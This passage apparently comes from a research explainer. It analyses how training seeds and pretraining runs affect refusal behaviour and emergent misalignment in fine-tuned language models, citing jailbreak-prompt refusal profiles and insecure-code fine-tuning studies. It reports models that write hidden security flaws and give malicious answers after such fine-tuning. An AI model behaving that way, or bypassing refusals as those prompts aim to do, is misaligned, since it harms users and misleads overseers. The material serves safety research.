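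It is hard to say what caused either result, because OpenAI doesn't disclose its fine-tuning method. Its log shows that it checked each new model against its usage policies before releasing it to the customer. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI also adds safety measures during training or when the model answers. These could explain the lower scores, and might also increase or reduce the spread. OpenAI flagged the researchers' account partway through, almost certainly because of the test requests for political persuasion, so the comparison of seeds uses 430 requests. The appendix suggests that variation between runs is not confined to small open models, though we can't know how much of it comes from the fine-tuning seed.

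Open models don't always become more harmful either. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a follow-up from the same institute, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on five harmless datasets. After five epochs, only Llama-3.2-1B was more harmful on average than before. The two models with 8 billion parameters were about as harmful as before, and Qwen-3-4B was safer. The conclusion could also depend on the test. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful requests.

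The choice of judge also affects the results. Some Qwen models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled many of these replies unsafe. Models trained on Dolly and Alpaca learn to write full answers, so this error is less likely in the earlier study. Vishnubhotla and colleagues show how their scores vary across LoRA settings, not seeds, so their results can't be used to estimate between-run variance.

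### Two seeds of Qwen3-8B

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, did train on refusals. They wanted Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter assistant model, to refuse requests for political persuasion but still answer factual questions about politics. They tried many mixtures of training data, mostly with one seed, and repeated three of them with a second. All three included harmful political requests paired with refusals. Two also included harmless requests paired with helpful answers, and one of those two also had factual political questions.

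The paper gives the standard deviation for each pair of runs after 12 epochs. Multiplying it by √2 gives the gap between the two runs. The gaps below are in percentage points, and the last column shows the largest gap for any of the three recipes at any epoch.

| Measure | Test requests | Refusals only | Refusals and harmless requests | Refusals, harmless requests and factual politics | Largest at any epoch |
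|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses political persuasion | 6,000 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Refuses factual political questions | 1,539 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| Refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous | 250 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 8.0 |
| Gives unsafe answers to harmful requests | 2,915 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 2.3 |

The largest gap, 8.0 points, is in refusals of harmless requests, but it is weak evidence that the seed has an effect. The gap is 20 answers out of 250, and López-Ávila and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 0.6. If it occurred in the refusals-only recipe, whose models refuse about 70% of these requests, sampling could give the difference between two runs a standard deviation of up to 4.1 points. The largest of 35 such comparisons could then easily reach 8 points even if the seed had no effect. The 4.1-point gap in refusals of political persuasion is much stronger evidence.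 With 6,000 requests, sampling noise contributes a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points to that difference, so the two runs almost certainly do differ.

The table partly supports the prediction that runs differ more where the data gives no guidance. The models trained only on refusals were nearly identical in how often they refused political persuasion, which their data covered, and differed more on harmless requests and factual questions, which it didn't cover. When the data also included factual political questions, the gap on such questions was only 0.4 points, but those two models refused under 2% of them, which leaves little room for a gap. The 4.1-point gap goes against the prediction, since that recipe's data contained more than 32,000 examples of refusing harmful political requests.

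Two seeds can show that a recipe's results vary, if the gap between them is clearly larger than sampling noise, but they give a very poor estimate of how much. If scores follow a normal distribution across runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 0.45 to 32 times the value calculated from two runs, or 0.6 to 2.9 times the value calculated from five. Close agreement between two runs is also weak evidence that a recipe gives consistent results, because two random draws land within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other about one time in seven. López-Ávila and colleagues therefore call their comparison a sensitivity check and make no claim of statistical significance.

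Even this rough check helps in judging their main results. Adding factual political questions to the training data cut refusals of such questions from 32.9% to 4.2%. That drop is more than four times the largest gap between seeds on that measure, so the seed is unlikely to explain it. Replacing helpful answers from another source with ones that Qwen3-8B had written itself cut refusals of harmless requests from 15.2% to 5.2%. This ten-point drop is not far above the largest gap between seeds, 8.0 points, so the comparison would be doubtful on its own. However, the same replacement with a different set of refusals cut the rate from 25.2% to 4.4%, which makes it more likely that the data had a real effect.

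## Refusals in 150 safety-trained models with known ancestry

The experiments with two or five seeds show that refusals vary when a developer repeats a fine-tuning run. They don't show how this variation compares with the effect of pretraining, which also depends partly on chance. Chang and colleagues built a set of models in which the two effects can be measured separately.

Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a collection of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). It includes 1-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 datasets, which differ in their sources and in how Ai2 filtered and mixed the text. Each dataset has three pretraining runs with different seeds, which gives 75 base models. They then put each base model through the same post-training twice, for 150 models in total. The post-training follows Tülu 3, with supervised fine-tuning on about 866,000 example conversations,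 110,800 of them about safety, followed by DPO on about 378,000 pairs of answers. The post-training seed sets only the order of the examples, since the recipe uses no dropout and adds no new weights.

Chang and colleagues then gave every model 3,212 prompts designed to bypass its refusals and get a harmful answer, and sampled 20 answers to each. A judge model, WildGuard, labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If 14 of a model's 20 answers to a prompt are refusals, its non-refusal rate on that prompt is 30%. A model's profile is the list of its non-refusal rates on all the prompts. They compared the profiles of models that share a base, models that share only a pretraining dataset, and models that share neither.

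### Removing sampling noise from a correlation

To compare two profiles they use the Pearson correlation, r, which is high when the prompts that often get past one model also often get past the other. An invented example with three models and four prompts shows what it measures:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average | Correlation with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 40% | 1 |
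| Model B | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 50% | 1 |
| Model C | 30% | 10% | 70% | 50% | 40% | 0.6 |

Model B has a higher rate of failing to refuse than Model A on every prompt, but their rates are perfectly correlated because both models fail most often on the same prompts. Model C has the same average failure rate as A but a lower correlation with it, because C fails on somewhat different prompts.

Sampling noise makes two models look less alike than they are. If a model's true non-refusal rate on a prompt is 50%, an estimate from 20 answers has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/20), or about 11 percentage points. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904. It uses each model's reliability, ρ, which is the share of the variance in its measured rates that comes from real differences between prompts. Noise adds to the variance of each model's rates, but if it is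 independent in the two models, it adds nothing on average to their covariance. Since r is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, noise multiplies the true correlation by √(ρ₁ρ₂). Dividing by the same quantity removes the effect:

corrected r = measured r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

To estimate a model's reliability, Chang and colleagues split its 20 answers per prompt into two sets of ten and correlate the two resulting profiles. Because ten answers give noisier rates than 20, they use the Spearman–Brown formula, ρ = 2h/(1 + h), to convert this correlation, h, into the reliability of the full set. For example, h = 0.896 gives a reliability of 0.945, which is typical of these models. In an early batch of twelve models, pairs with the same base had a measured correlation of 0.930. Dividing by 0.945 to correct for sampling noise gives 0.984, so noise accounted for most of the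 shortfall from 1 and real differences between the models for the rest.

### Which prompts get past a model

The table gives the corrected correlations for the 150 models. The last column shows how often one model in a pair failed to refuse a prompt at least 90% of the time while the other failed at most 10%.

| What the two models share | Correlation | 95% interval | Correlation without general effects | Prompts at opposite extremes |
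|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.984 | 0.982 to 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.0004% |
| Pretraining dataset only | 0.811 | 0.804 to 0.817 | 0.421 | 0.21% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.766 to 0.788 | 0.365 | 0.39% |

A new post-training seed hardly changes which prompts get past a model. A new pretraining run changes this much more, and also changing the dataset adds little. Within each of the 25 datasets, every pair of models with a shared base correlates at 0.966 or more, and no pair that shares only the dataset correlates above 0.857. These results contradict Chang and colleagues' prediction that the dataset would matter at least as much as the pretraining run.

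Even models that share nothing correlate at 0.779, because nearly every model refuses the most blatant requests and some prompts work on nearly every model. Chang and colleagues removed much of this common pattern for 1,212 of the prompts, each combining one of 91 prompt types with one of 300 harmful requests. For each model, they estimated how effective each prompt type is and how hard each request is to refuse, then subtracted both. The fourth column of the table gives the remaining correlations. Models with a shared base still agree closely about individual combinations, while models from separate pretraining runs agree much less.

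These results complicate the prediction that runs differ wherever the fine-tuning data leaves a behaviour open. No safety dataset specifies exactly how a model should respond to thousands of unusual prompts, yet two models post-trained from the same base respond almost identically. The base model seems to determine much of the behaviour that the fine-tuning data leaves unspecified, as with the passive sentences in McCoy and colleagues' experiment.

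The seed has more influence on which prompt type is most effective. The top type is the same for 67% of pairs with a shared base (95% interval 55% to 79%) and for 27% of pairs that share only a dataset (19% to 35%). Full rankings of the 91 types correlate at 0.980 within same-base pairs, so where the top types differ, they are probably almost equally effective. Each type's score also rests on only 5 to 24 prompts, so sampling noise can change which type ranks first.

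A profile is distinctive enough to identify a model's base. Chang and colleagues took one post-trained model from each of the 75 bases as a reference, then matched each of the other 75 models to the reference with the closest profile. All 75 matches were correct. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, 98% were still correct on average. Identifying the pretraining dataset of a model from an unfamiliar base was much harder. They got 24 of 50 right, while guessing would get only about two.

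They also looked for the source of these differences inside the models. For each prompt, they measured how strongly a model's activations point in a direction that separates harmful from harmless instructions. They then replaced one model's values, prompt by prompt, with those from a model with a different pretraining run. The refusal profiles of two such models are less correlated than those of two models with a shared base, and the replacement closed about half of that gap. Assigning the values to the wrong prompts moved the profiles further apart. A good part of the difference between pretraining runs seems to come from how strongly each model's activations mark a particular prompt as one to refuse.

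Pretraining runs can also differ in this way before any safety training. Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten pretraining seeds at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, but two runs agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice questions, with a κ of about 0.5.

### How often a model fails to refuse

Developers often care more about how frequently a model fails than about which prompts make it fail. Chang and colleagues therefore also averaged each model's non-refusal rates over all the prompts and divided the variance of these averages into three parts. They attributed differences between two post-trainings of one base to the post-training seed, differences between the three bases of one dataset that the seed doesn't explain to the base, and any remaining variance to the dataset.

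The dataset accounts for 49% of the variance (95% interval 12% to 70%), the base model for 32% (16% to 59%) and the post-training seed for 19% (11% to 37%). The intervals are wide enough that the ranking of the three is uncertain.

The dataset has the largest estimated share here, although it had little influence on which prompts a model fails to refuse. Both results can hold because a change that affects all prompts equally does not affect a correlation. In the invented example, model B fails to refuse ten points more often than A, and their correlation is still 1. A pretraining dataset seems mostly to make a model more or less permissive overall, while the particular pretraining run has more influence on which prompts it fails to refuse.

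The post-training seed also changes the overall refusal rate more than the pattern of refusals. In a separate check on another Ai2 model, OLMo 2 1B, Chang and colleagues ran DPO three times from one fine-tuned model, changing only the order of the preference pairs. The resulting models refused 37.3%, 30.9% and 29.7% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Repeating post-training with the same seed changed the rate by only 0.6 points. On harmful prompts, the refusal profiles of models with different DPO seeds still correlated at 0.981 to 0.989.

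Percentages of variance can mislead, because each source's share depends on how large the others are. If the 25 datasets had been more varied, the dataset's share would have been larger and the seed's smaller, even if the seed's effect stayed the same. Standard deviations are more useful for assessing a difference between two models. On the judge's scale, they are 3.5 percentage points for the dataset, 2.7 for the base and 2.1 for the post-training seed. Sampling noise adds only 0.15 points, because each average covers more than 60,000 answers.

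The shares also depend on the judge and the prompts. Chang and colleagues corrected the main figures (49%, 32% and 19%) for the judge's errors. The figures below are uncorrected, so the first row differs slightly from the main figures.

| Prompts and judge | Dataset | Base model | Post-training seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that try to bypass refusals, WildGuard | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| The same prompts, judged by Qwen3Guard | 23% | 49% | 28% |
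| Plain harmful requests, WildGuard | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| Harmless requests, WildGuard | 12% | 72% | 16% |

With Qwen3Guard as the judge, the base model accounts for more than twice as much of the variation as the dataset. On harmless requests, the base model's share is 72%, so how often a model refuses them seems to depend heavily on the particular pretraining run. The post-training seed has a real but smaller share in every row.

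When models share a base, they also share its pretraining dataset, so only the post-training part of the variance remains. Among models with the same pretraining dataset, sharing a base removes about 32/(32 + 19), or 63%, of the variance in the main measure. The rough estimate from D'Amour and colleagues' experiment on gender associations in BERT was only 30%. The two experiments differ in almost every respect, so the gap may have many causes, and BERT's randomly initialised classifier is a plausible one. The 63% is also uncertain, because Chang and colleagues can't rule out that the post-training seed contributes as much variance as the base.

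### What fixing the seed leaves unfixed

A pretraining seed in DataDecide sets both the initial weights and the order of the data. To test whether two runs with the same seed produce nearly the same model, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the bases twice more with its original seed. They confirmed that the initial weights matched the original run's, then post-trained each rerun with four seeds.

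Models from different runs with this pretraining seed correlated at 0.844 on average (95% interval 0.835 to 0.853). For the same dataset, the average was 0.814 for models from runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models with the same base. Sharing a seed therefore produced only about 18% of the increase in correlation that came from sharing a base.

The runs diverged because the GPUs did not do their calculations in the same order. In a short test with identical settings, almost all the groups of weights differed after one step, by a few millionths of their size. These differences grew throughout training. By the end, the distance between the first rerun's weights and the original's was 94% of the distance between the weights of two runs with different seeds.

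Different hardware was probably not the main cause. The original run used Ai2's machines and both reruns used the researchers' own, yet the two reruns correlated at only 0.851 with each other. Chang and colleagues also trained one base that shared only its initial weights with the original run and another that shared only its data order. Neither detectably increased agreement. Even the small advantage of sharing the whole seed is doubtful, because it comes from one seed and doesn't extend to harmless requests, where same-seed runs correlated at 0.819, compared with 0.851 for runs with different seeds.

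Post-training was far more repeatable. Chang and colleagues post-trained twelve models a second time from the same base models with the same post-training seeds, but divided the work among the GPUs differently. The profiles of the two versions had a corrected correlation of 0.9999, so they matched as closely as repeated measurements of a single model. Refusal rates changed by at most 2.2 percentage points on any of seven test sets. The weights differed only about a quarter as much as they did with a new post-training seed.

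The likely reason is that post-training is shorter and starts from a network that already works, so rounding errors have less opportunity to grow. Chang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it may not hold for longer post-training or for reinforcement learning.

The seed largely determines a model's refusals in this post-training recipe, but in pretraining it identifies a run without determining the outcome. "A different pretraining seed" in these results therefore means "another pretraining run", and two models have the same base only if they started from the same saved weights. A company that lost its base model's weights could not recover the same refusals by training again from the recorded seed.

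### Changing the safety data on one base

All the models so far had the same post-training data, but in an appendix Chang and colleagues changed it. This lets us compare models from the same base against a measured noise floor. They replaced the 110,800 safety examples in the supervised fine-tuning data with the same number from other public sources. The new examples contained as many refusals of harmful requests as the old ones, but no refusals of harmless requests. Everything else stayed the same, including the DPO stage. They post-trained the three bases of one dataset on the new mixture, using two seeds for each base.

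| Models compared | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same base, original safety data, different seeds | 0.985 | 0.983 to 0.987 |
| Same base, new safety data, different seeds | 0.966 | 0.962 to 0.970 |
| Same base, original and new safety data | 0.558 | 0.537 to 0.577 |
| Different base from the same dataset, original and new safety data | 0.470 | 0.446 to 0.490 |

The first two rows show the values to expect from noise alone. The third row is far below both, so changing the safety data clearly altered which prompts these models fail to refuse.

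Changing the safety data also had a larger effect than a new pretraining run, which lowers the correlation only to 0.814 when the safety data stays the same. Chang and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and because of this result they limit their conclusion about the importance of the pretraining run to models with the same post-training. Under the new data, pairs with a shared base still correlated more than pairs without one, so the base remained detectable, but it was no longer the main influence on the profile.

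Most of the drop came from prompts similar to the removed examples. Of the 3,212 test prompts, 2,000 come from WildJailbreak, which also supplied nearly half of the original safety examples. On these prompts, models with the same base but different safety data correlated at only 0.390, compared with 0.821 on the other 1,212. Even the higher figure is well below the 0.970 to 0.983 for a change of seed alone. This fits the idea that the data largely determines behaviour on prompts that resemble it. It also means that the size of a recipe's effect depends on how closely the test resembles the training data.

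The average non-refusal rate fell from 49% to 25%, although Chang and colleagues had expected it to rise. Part of this drop may come from errors by the judge, WildGuard. In an audit of the twelve original models, only about 60% of the answers WildGuard counted as non-refusals were correctly classified, which puts the models' true rates at about 27% to 30%. In an audit of the models with new safety data, 76% were correct, which puts their true rate at about 19%. The real drop may therefore be closer to ten points than to 24. That is still large compared with the effect of the post-training seed, and the rates measured by WildGuard also fell by 14 to 16 points for models pretrained on two other datasets.

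*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) reports a separate experiment on six OLMo-2-1B base models that differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the models performed within about one point of each other. The same DPO then lowered refusals by an average of 32.2 percentage points over three seeds in the models whose pretraining ended with web text, and by 24.0 points in those whose pretraining ended with safety text.

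### A lenient judge and small models

WildGuard mistook many refusals for non-refusals in the main experiment too, though it caught almost every real non-refusal. Chang and colleagues found this by labelling 400 answers from the 150 models by hand. Correcting for these errors lowers the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8% (95% interval 23.0% to 32.4%).

The correlations are less sensitive to such errors. If the judge doubled every rate, the correlation would not change. But models with the same base tend to write nearly identical answers, so the judge may make the same mistake on both and exaggerate their agreement. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written them or how the judge had labelled them. With their labels, the correlation was 0.635 between models with the same base and 0.479 between models that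 shared only a dataset, without correction for sampling noise. The difference of 0.156 has a 95% interval of 0.036 to 0.294. The judge's labels gave a difference of 0.203 on the same answers. The check supports the conclusion that a shared base matters, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

The largest models in the study have 1 billion parameters, much smaller than the assistants most people use. Versions with 150 million and 300 million parameters gave similar results, with correlations of 0.988 and 0.981 for models with the same base. This is some evidence that the agreement doesn't depend on size, though the range is too narrow to predict results for a model a hundred times larger. Repeating pretraining at larger sizes takes a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues cite ten runs of a model with 7 billion parameters that took about 15,000 GPU-hours each. Estimating the noise floor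 for a same-base comparison takes much less compute because it requires repeating only the post-training.

All the models also went through one family of post-training recipes, which stopped before reinforcement learning and randomized only the order of the examples. Recipes with LoRA, dropout or reinforcement learning have more sources of randomness, so their runs could agree less than these did. Fraser and colleagues, who used LoRA on much smaller datasets, saw gaps between seeds of up to nine points. The standard deviation of 2.1 points therefore describes this recipe on these prompts, and measuring the variation for another recipe requires repeated runs of that recipe.

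## Emergent misalignment in repeated runs

Chang and colleagues' safety data gave their models plenty of guidance on what to refuse, but in experiments on emergent misalignment, the fine-tuning data contains nothing about the behaviour researchers later test. In the original 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, answered with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that these answers mostly disappeared when Betley and colleagues instead trained on the same flawed code presented as material for a security course.

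Many later experiments copy the scoring method used by Betley and colleagues. A judge model gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence, which excludes gibberish. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. A difference in misalignment rate between two runs therefore means little unless both models answered the same questions.

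A repeat of the experiment can give a very different rate even on the same questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code again, and 7.5% of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% for a control model trained on secure code. Chance in training may explain some of the drop from 20% to 7.5%, but the judging may also have differed, and OpenAI may have since changed its undisclosed fine-tuning method.

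### Three seeds per recipe

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o with three seeds per dataset. Besides insecure code, they used advice in eight domains, such as health, law and car maintenance. Each domain had 6,000 questions and three sets of answers, one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. They tested the models on 44 of Betley and colleagues' questions and graded the responses with a stricter judge. Wrong answers produced broad misalignment in every domain and correct answers didn't, so a single seed would probably have revealed the effect.

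Wang and colleagues also found that subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment, on average, than obviously wrong advice. One run of each could easily have given the opposite result, but each average covers 24 runs (eight domains with three seeds each), which reduces the effect of chance in training to about a fifth of what it is in one run. The judge treats absurd or satirical answers as incoherent, and Wang and colleagues replaced incoherent answers with new samples. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers, so replacing them may have lowered those models' scores in every run, and extra runs would not correct this.

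In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025), of the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, looked for a subtler effect. Cundy suspected that LoRA itself was partly responsible for the misalignment. If the added matrices are too small to teach the model a new coding habit, training might instead strengthen a malicious persona that the model already has. Very small matrices would teach the model little of anything, and very large ones could teach the coding habit directly, so misalignment should peak in between. To test this, Cundy fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned coding model, at 18 LoRA ranks from 2 to 512 (the rank is the number of rows in the matrix A), with three seeds per rank, for a total of 54 runs.

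Average misalignment did peak at a rank of around 50. But only about 2% of answers were misaligned overall, most of the effect came from two questions, and Cundy calls the results "quite noisy". For a rough estimate of the noise, suppose each model gives 400 answers, 50 to each of the eight questions. At a rate of 2%, sampling alone would give each model's score a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, or 0.4 points after averaging over three seeds. Across 18 ranks, the highest average would then typically exceed the lowest by about 1.5 points even if neither rank nor seed had any effect.

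A smooth rise and fall over neighbouring ranks is better evidence than the height of the peak, and Cundy describes a clear overall trend. However, part of the fall occurs above rank 192, where Cundy also changed the training setup slightly by storing the model's weights at lower precision to save memory.

Nadaf gives misalignment rates for individual seeds. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the insecure code with three seeds and sampled 400 answers to the eight questions from each model. After 375 training steps, 5.25%, 4.25% and 2.25% of the answers were misaligned. The highest rate is more than twice the lowest, but the rates represent only 21, 17 and 9 answers. Their standard deviation is 1.5 points, and sampling alone would produce about 1.0. A chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.08, so it is unclear whether the three models differ. The rates after 180 steps (4.25%, 1.75%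 and 2.75%) are also inconclusive. Nadaf would have needed about 4,200 answers from each model to reduce the sampling noise to 0.3 points.

More surprisingly, the control models, trained on the same code presented as teaching material, gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for models trained on it as ordinary code. The contrast that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o was absent here and, if anything, reversed. But the ranges overlap, so a researcher who trained only one model of each kind could have got 5.2% for ordinary code and 4.5% for teaching material, and reported a weak version of the original finding.

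Some papers that use several seeds report only a combined figure. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on insecure code and then on harmless conversations, and gives results calculated across three seeds. Combining seeds is a good way to estimate a recipe's average, but three models with rates of 0%, 0% and 30% would give the same figure as three models at 10%. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports an average emergent misalignment rate of 18.0% across five models with five seeds each, with a standard deviation of 19.0 points. The paper attributes this spread partly to differences between the five models, so it doesn't measure the variation between identical runs alone.

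Many experiments are not repeated because repeats take too much computing. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 8 models on 13 datasets, which gave 104 combinations, too many to repeat with several seeds. They measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and found that models with similar overall rates of it can misbehave in quite different ways. Without repeated runs, it is hard to know how much of a model's mix of misbehaviour would return in a second run.

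### Twelve models with two seeds each

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on both insecure and secure code, and repeated their runs. Each run used LoRA without dropout and made one pass through 5,400 examples in 43 steps.

Schreiber and Goldstein gave each model 240 unfinished sentences, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", and sampled three completions of each. A judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The misalignment score is the average rating of the model trained on secure code minus that of the model trained on insecure code. A positive score means that training on insecure code left the model less aligned than training on secure code did. Schreiber and Goldstein say that a model shows emergent misalignment if this score is positive and statistically significant (p < 0.05).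 They call the effect consistent if it appears with both seeds and inconsistent if it appears with only one.

The table gives their results for the five models that passed with at least one seed and for one model that they count as unaffected. The last column is a new calculation from their figures and tests whether the two seeds' results differ.

| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 | Label | Gap | p-value for the gap |
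|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) | Consistent | 1.36 | unknown |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) | Consistent | 0.19 | unknown |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) | Inconsistent | 1.07 | about 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) | Inconsistent | 0.95 | about 0.49 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) | Inconsistent | 0.66 | about 0.07 |
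| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | Unaffected | 0.70 | about 0.005 |

Two models show the effect with both seeds, and three show it with only one. Judging by their names, the first two are instruction-tuned and the other three are pretrained only. Schreiber and Goldstein count six unaffected models in the text, but their main table lists seven. Their count of six omits Llama-3.1-8B, which has no score for seed 200.

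Schreiber and Goldstein don't explain what the seed controlled. There was no dropout, so the seed could have set the starting values of the LoRA matrices, the order of the examples, the sampling of the completions, or some combination. If it controlled only the sampling, the two columns would describe one trained model tested twice. That seems unlikely, because the paper reports training progress separately for each seed. At step 8, for example, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task with one seed and 100% with the other, although resampling could also shift that measure.

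### Testing the label "inconsistent"

If one result is significant and another isn't, the two results may still be compatible with each other. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base is a good example. With seed 100, its score is 1.34 and the p-value is 0.205. A p-value of 0.205 corresponds to a score about 1.27 standard errors from zero, so the standard error must be about 1.34/1.27, or 1.06. The same steps give 0.89 for seed 200. The standard error of the difference between the seeds is then

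√(1.06² + 0.89²) ≈ 1.38

The two scores are 0.95 apart, or 0.69 standard errors. A gap at least that large would occur about half the time if the underlying scores were identical.

For the other two inconsistent models, the paper reports only that the seed 200 p-value is below 0.001. If their seed 200 scores are as precise as their seed 100 scores, the gaps between the two seeds' scores have p-values of about 0.14 and 0.07. So all three models are labelled inconsistent because only one of their two scores passed a threshold, and none gives good evidence that the seed changed the outcome.

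The best evidence of a real difference between seeds comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Schreiber and Goldstein count as unaffected. With seed 100, the model trained on insecure code was slightly more misaligned than its control. With seed 200, it was slightly less misaligned, and that result is statistically significant on its own. The gap between the seeds has a p-value of about 0.005. Seven models have exact p-values for both seeds. If the seed made no difference in any of them, the smallest of the seven p-values for the gap would be this low about 3% of the time.

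The labels also don't follow the size of the effect. DeepSeek-V3.1 is labeled consistent but has the largest gap between seeds of any model in the experiment. Two of the inconsistent models, Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, have average scores of 1.53 and 1.82, both higher than the 1.12 of the consistent Qwen3-235B. One of the paper's main conclusions, that consistent emergent misalignment occurs only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, depends on these labels. Llama-3.1-70B missed the significance threshold with seed 100 by 0.001, and if its p-value had been 0.049, a model with 70 billion parameters would have counted as consistent. The broader finding that larger models tend to be affected more doesn't depend on the labels in this way, although with 13 models it is still tentative.

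Some scores are imprecise because they rest on few completions. Ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 can't have a standard deviation much above 5, so 720 completions from each model would give a standard error of at most 0.26. The standard error for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base was 1.06, which corresponds to at most about 45 completions from each model, if both contributed equally. Schreiber and Goldstein excluded completions they classed as code, which probably explains why so few remained. If a model answers most prompts with code, few completions are left to judge, and its score may not be statistically significant even if those completions are quite malicious.

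A more basic problem is that the p-values, including those in the last column of the table, account only for sampling noise. Schreiber and Goldstein calculate them by comparing completions from one insecure-code model with completions from one secure-code model, and each model is a single training run whose outcome depends partly on chance. A p-value below 0.001 is therefore strong evidence that these two models differ, but not that the two fine-tuning recipes have different effects. For example, a researcher who had only seed 200 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct could have reported, with statistical significance, that insecure code makes the model safer.

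Eleven models have scores for both seeds, which allows a rough estimate of the total spread. Dividing the sum of the squared gaps by 22 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.53 points between seeds, including sampling noise. DeepSeek-V3.1's average score of 3.74 is too large for chance in training to be a plausible explanation. Scores below about 1 from a single seed are much less reliable. The estimate assumes that all the models vary equally, but the instruction-tuned models with 30 billion parameters or fewer mostly had smaller gaps.

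Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned the 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all of them became significantly misaligned. They point out that medical advice directly concerns harm and safety, as many of the test sentences do, while code doesn't. This fits the idea that outcomes depend less on chance when the fine-tuning data resembles the test. But the paper gives only one medical result per model, so the scores may also vary just as much between runs and be too high for the variation to change whether a model counts as significantly misaligned.

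### When misalignment appears

A run's score also depends on when training stops. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model at intervals and looked for what they call the safe step, the last checkpoint at which the insecure-code model was not significantly more misaligned than its control.

| Model | Safe step, seed 100 | Safe step, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24 | 12 |
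| Llama-3.1-70B | no significant misalignment at the end | 28 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | no significant misalignment at the end | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | no significant misalignment at the end | 36 |

In the three inconsistent models, the affected run passed the threshold only in the last third of training. All three models would have counted as unaffected with both seeds if training had stopped at step 28, and the other seed might also have passed the threshold with more training. The label may therefore depend on when the developer stops training, as well as on the model and the seed.

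An invented example shows how timing can create a gap between runs. Suppose two runs differ only in their random seed, and both start with a misalignment score of zero. Run A's score starts to rise after step 12 and run B's after step 24, each by 0.1 points per step until it levels off at 1.2. At step 24 run A has reached 1.2 and run B is still at zero, but by step 36 they are equal again. A developer who tested only at step 24 would wrongly conclude that the seed determines whether the model becomes misaligned, when it affects only the timing.

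Qwen3-235B may be a case of this. Its safe steps with the two seeds are 12 steps apart, but its final scores differ by only 0.19 points. DeepSeek-V3.1's safe step is 8 with both seeds, but its final scores are 1.36 points apart, so a difference in when misalignment began doesn't explain that gap.

Even the difference in Qwen3-235B's safe steps could be noise. According to the paper, checkpoints were five steps apart, but the safe steps in the table are all multiples of four, which suggests a spacing of four. That would put the two seeds three checkpoints apart. A safe step is the last checkpoint without a significant result, so a single missed detection can make it much later. If a model is already misaligned by step 16 but each test has only a 70% chance of detecting it, there is a 30% chance that the test at step 24 misses it. The safe step would then be 24 or later, even if the tests at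 steps 16 and 20 found clear misalignment. Plotting the score at each checkpoint for both seeds would show the timing more reliably.

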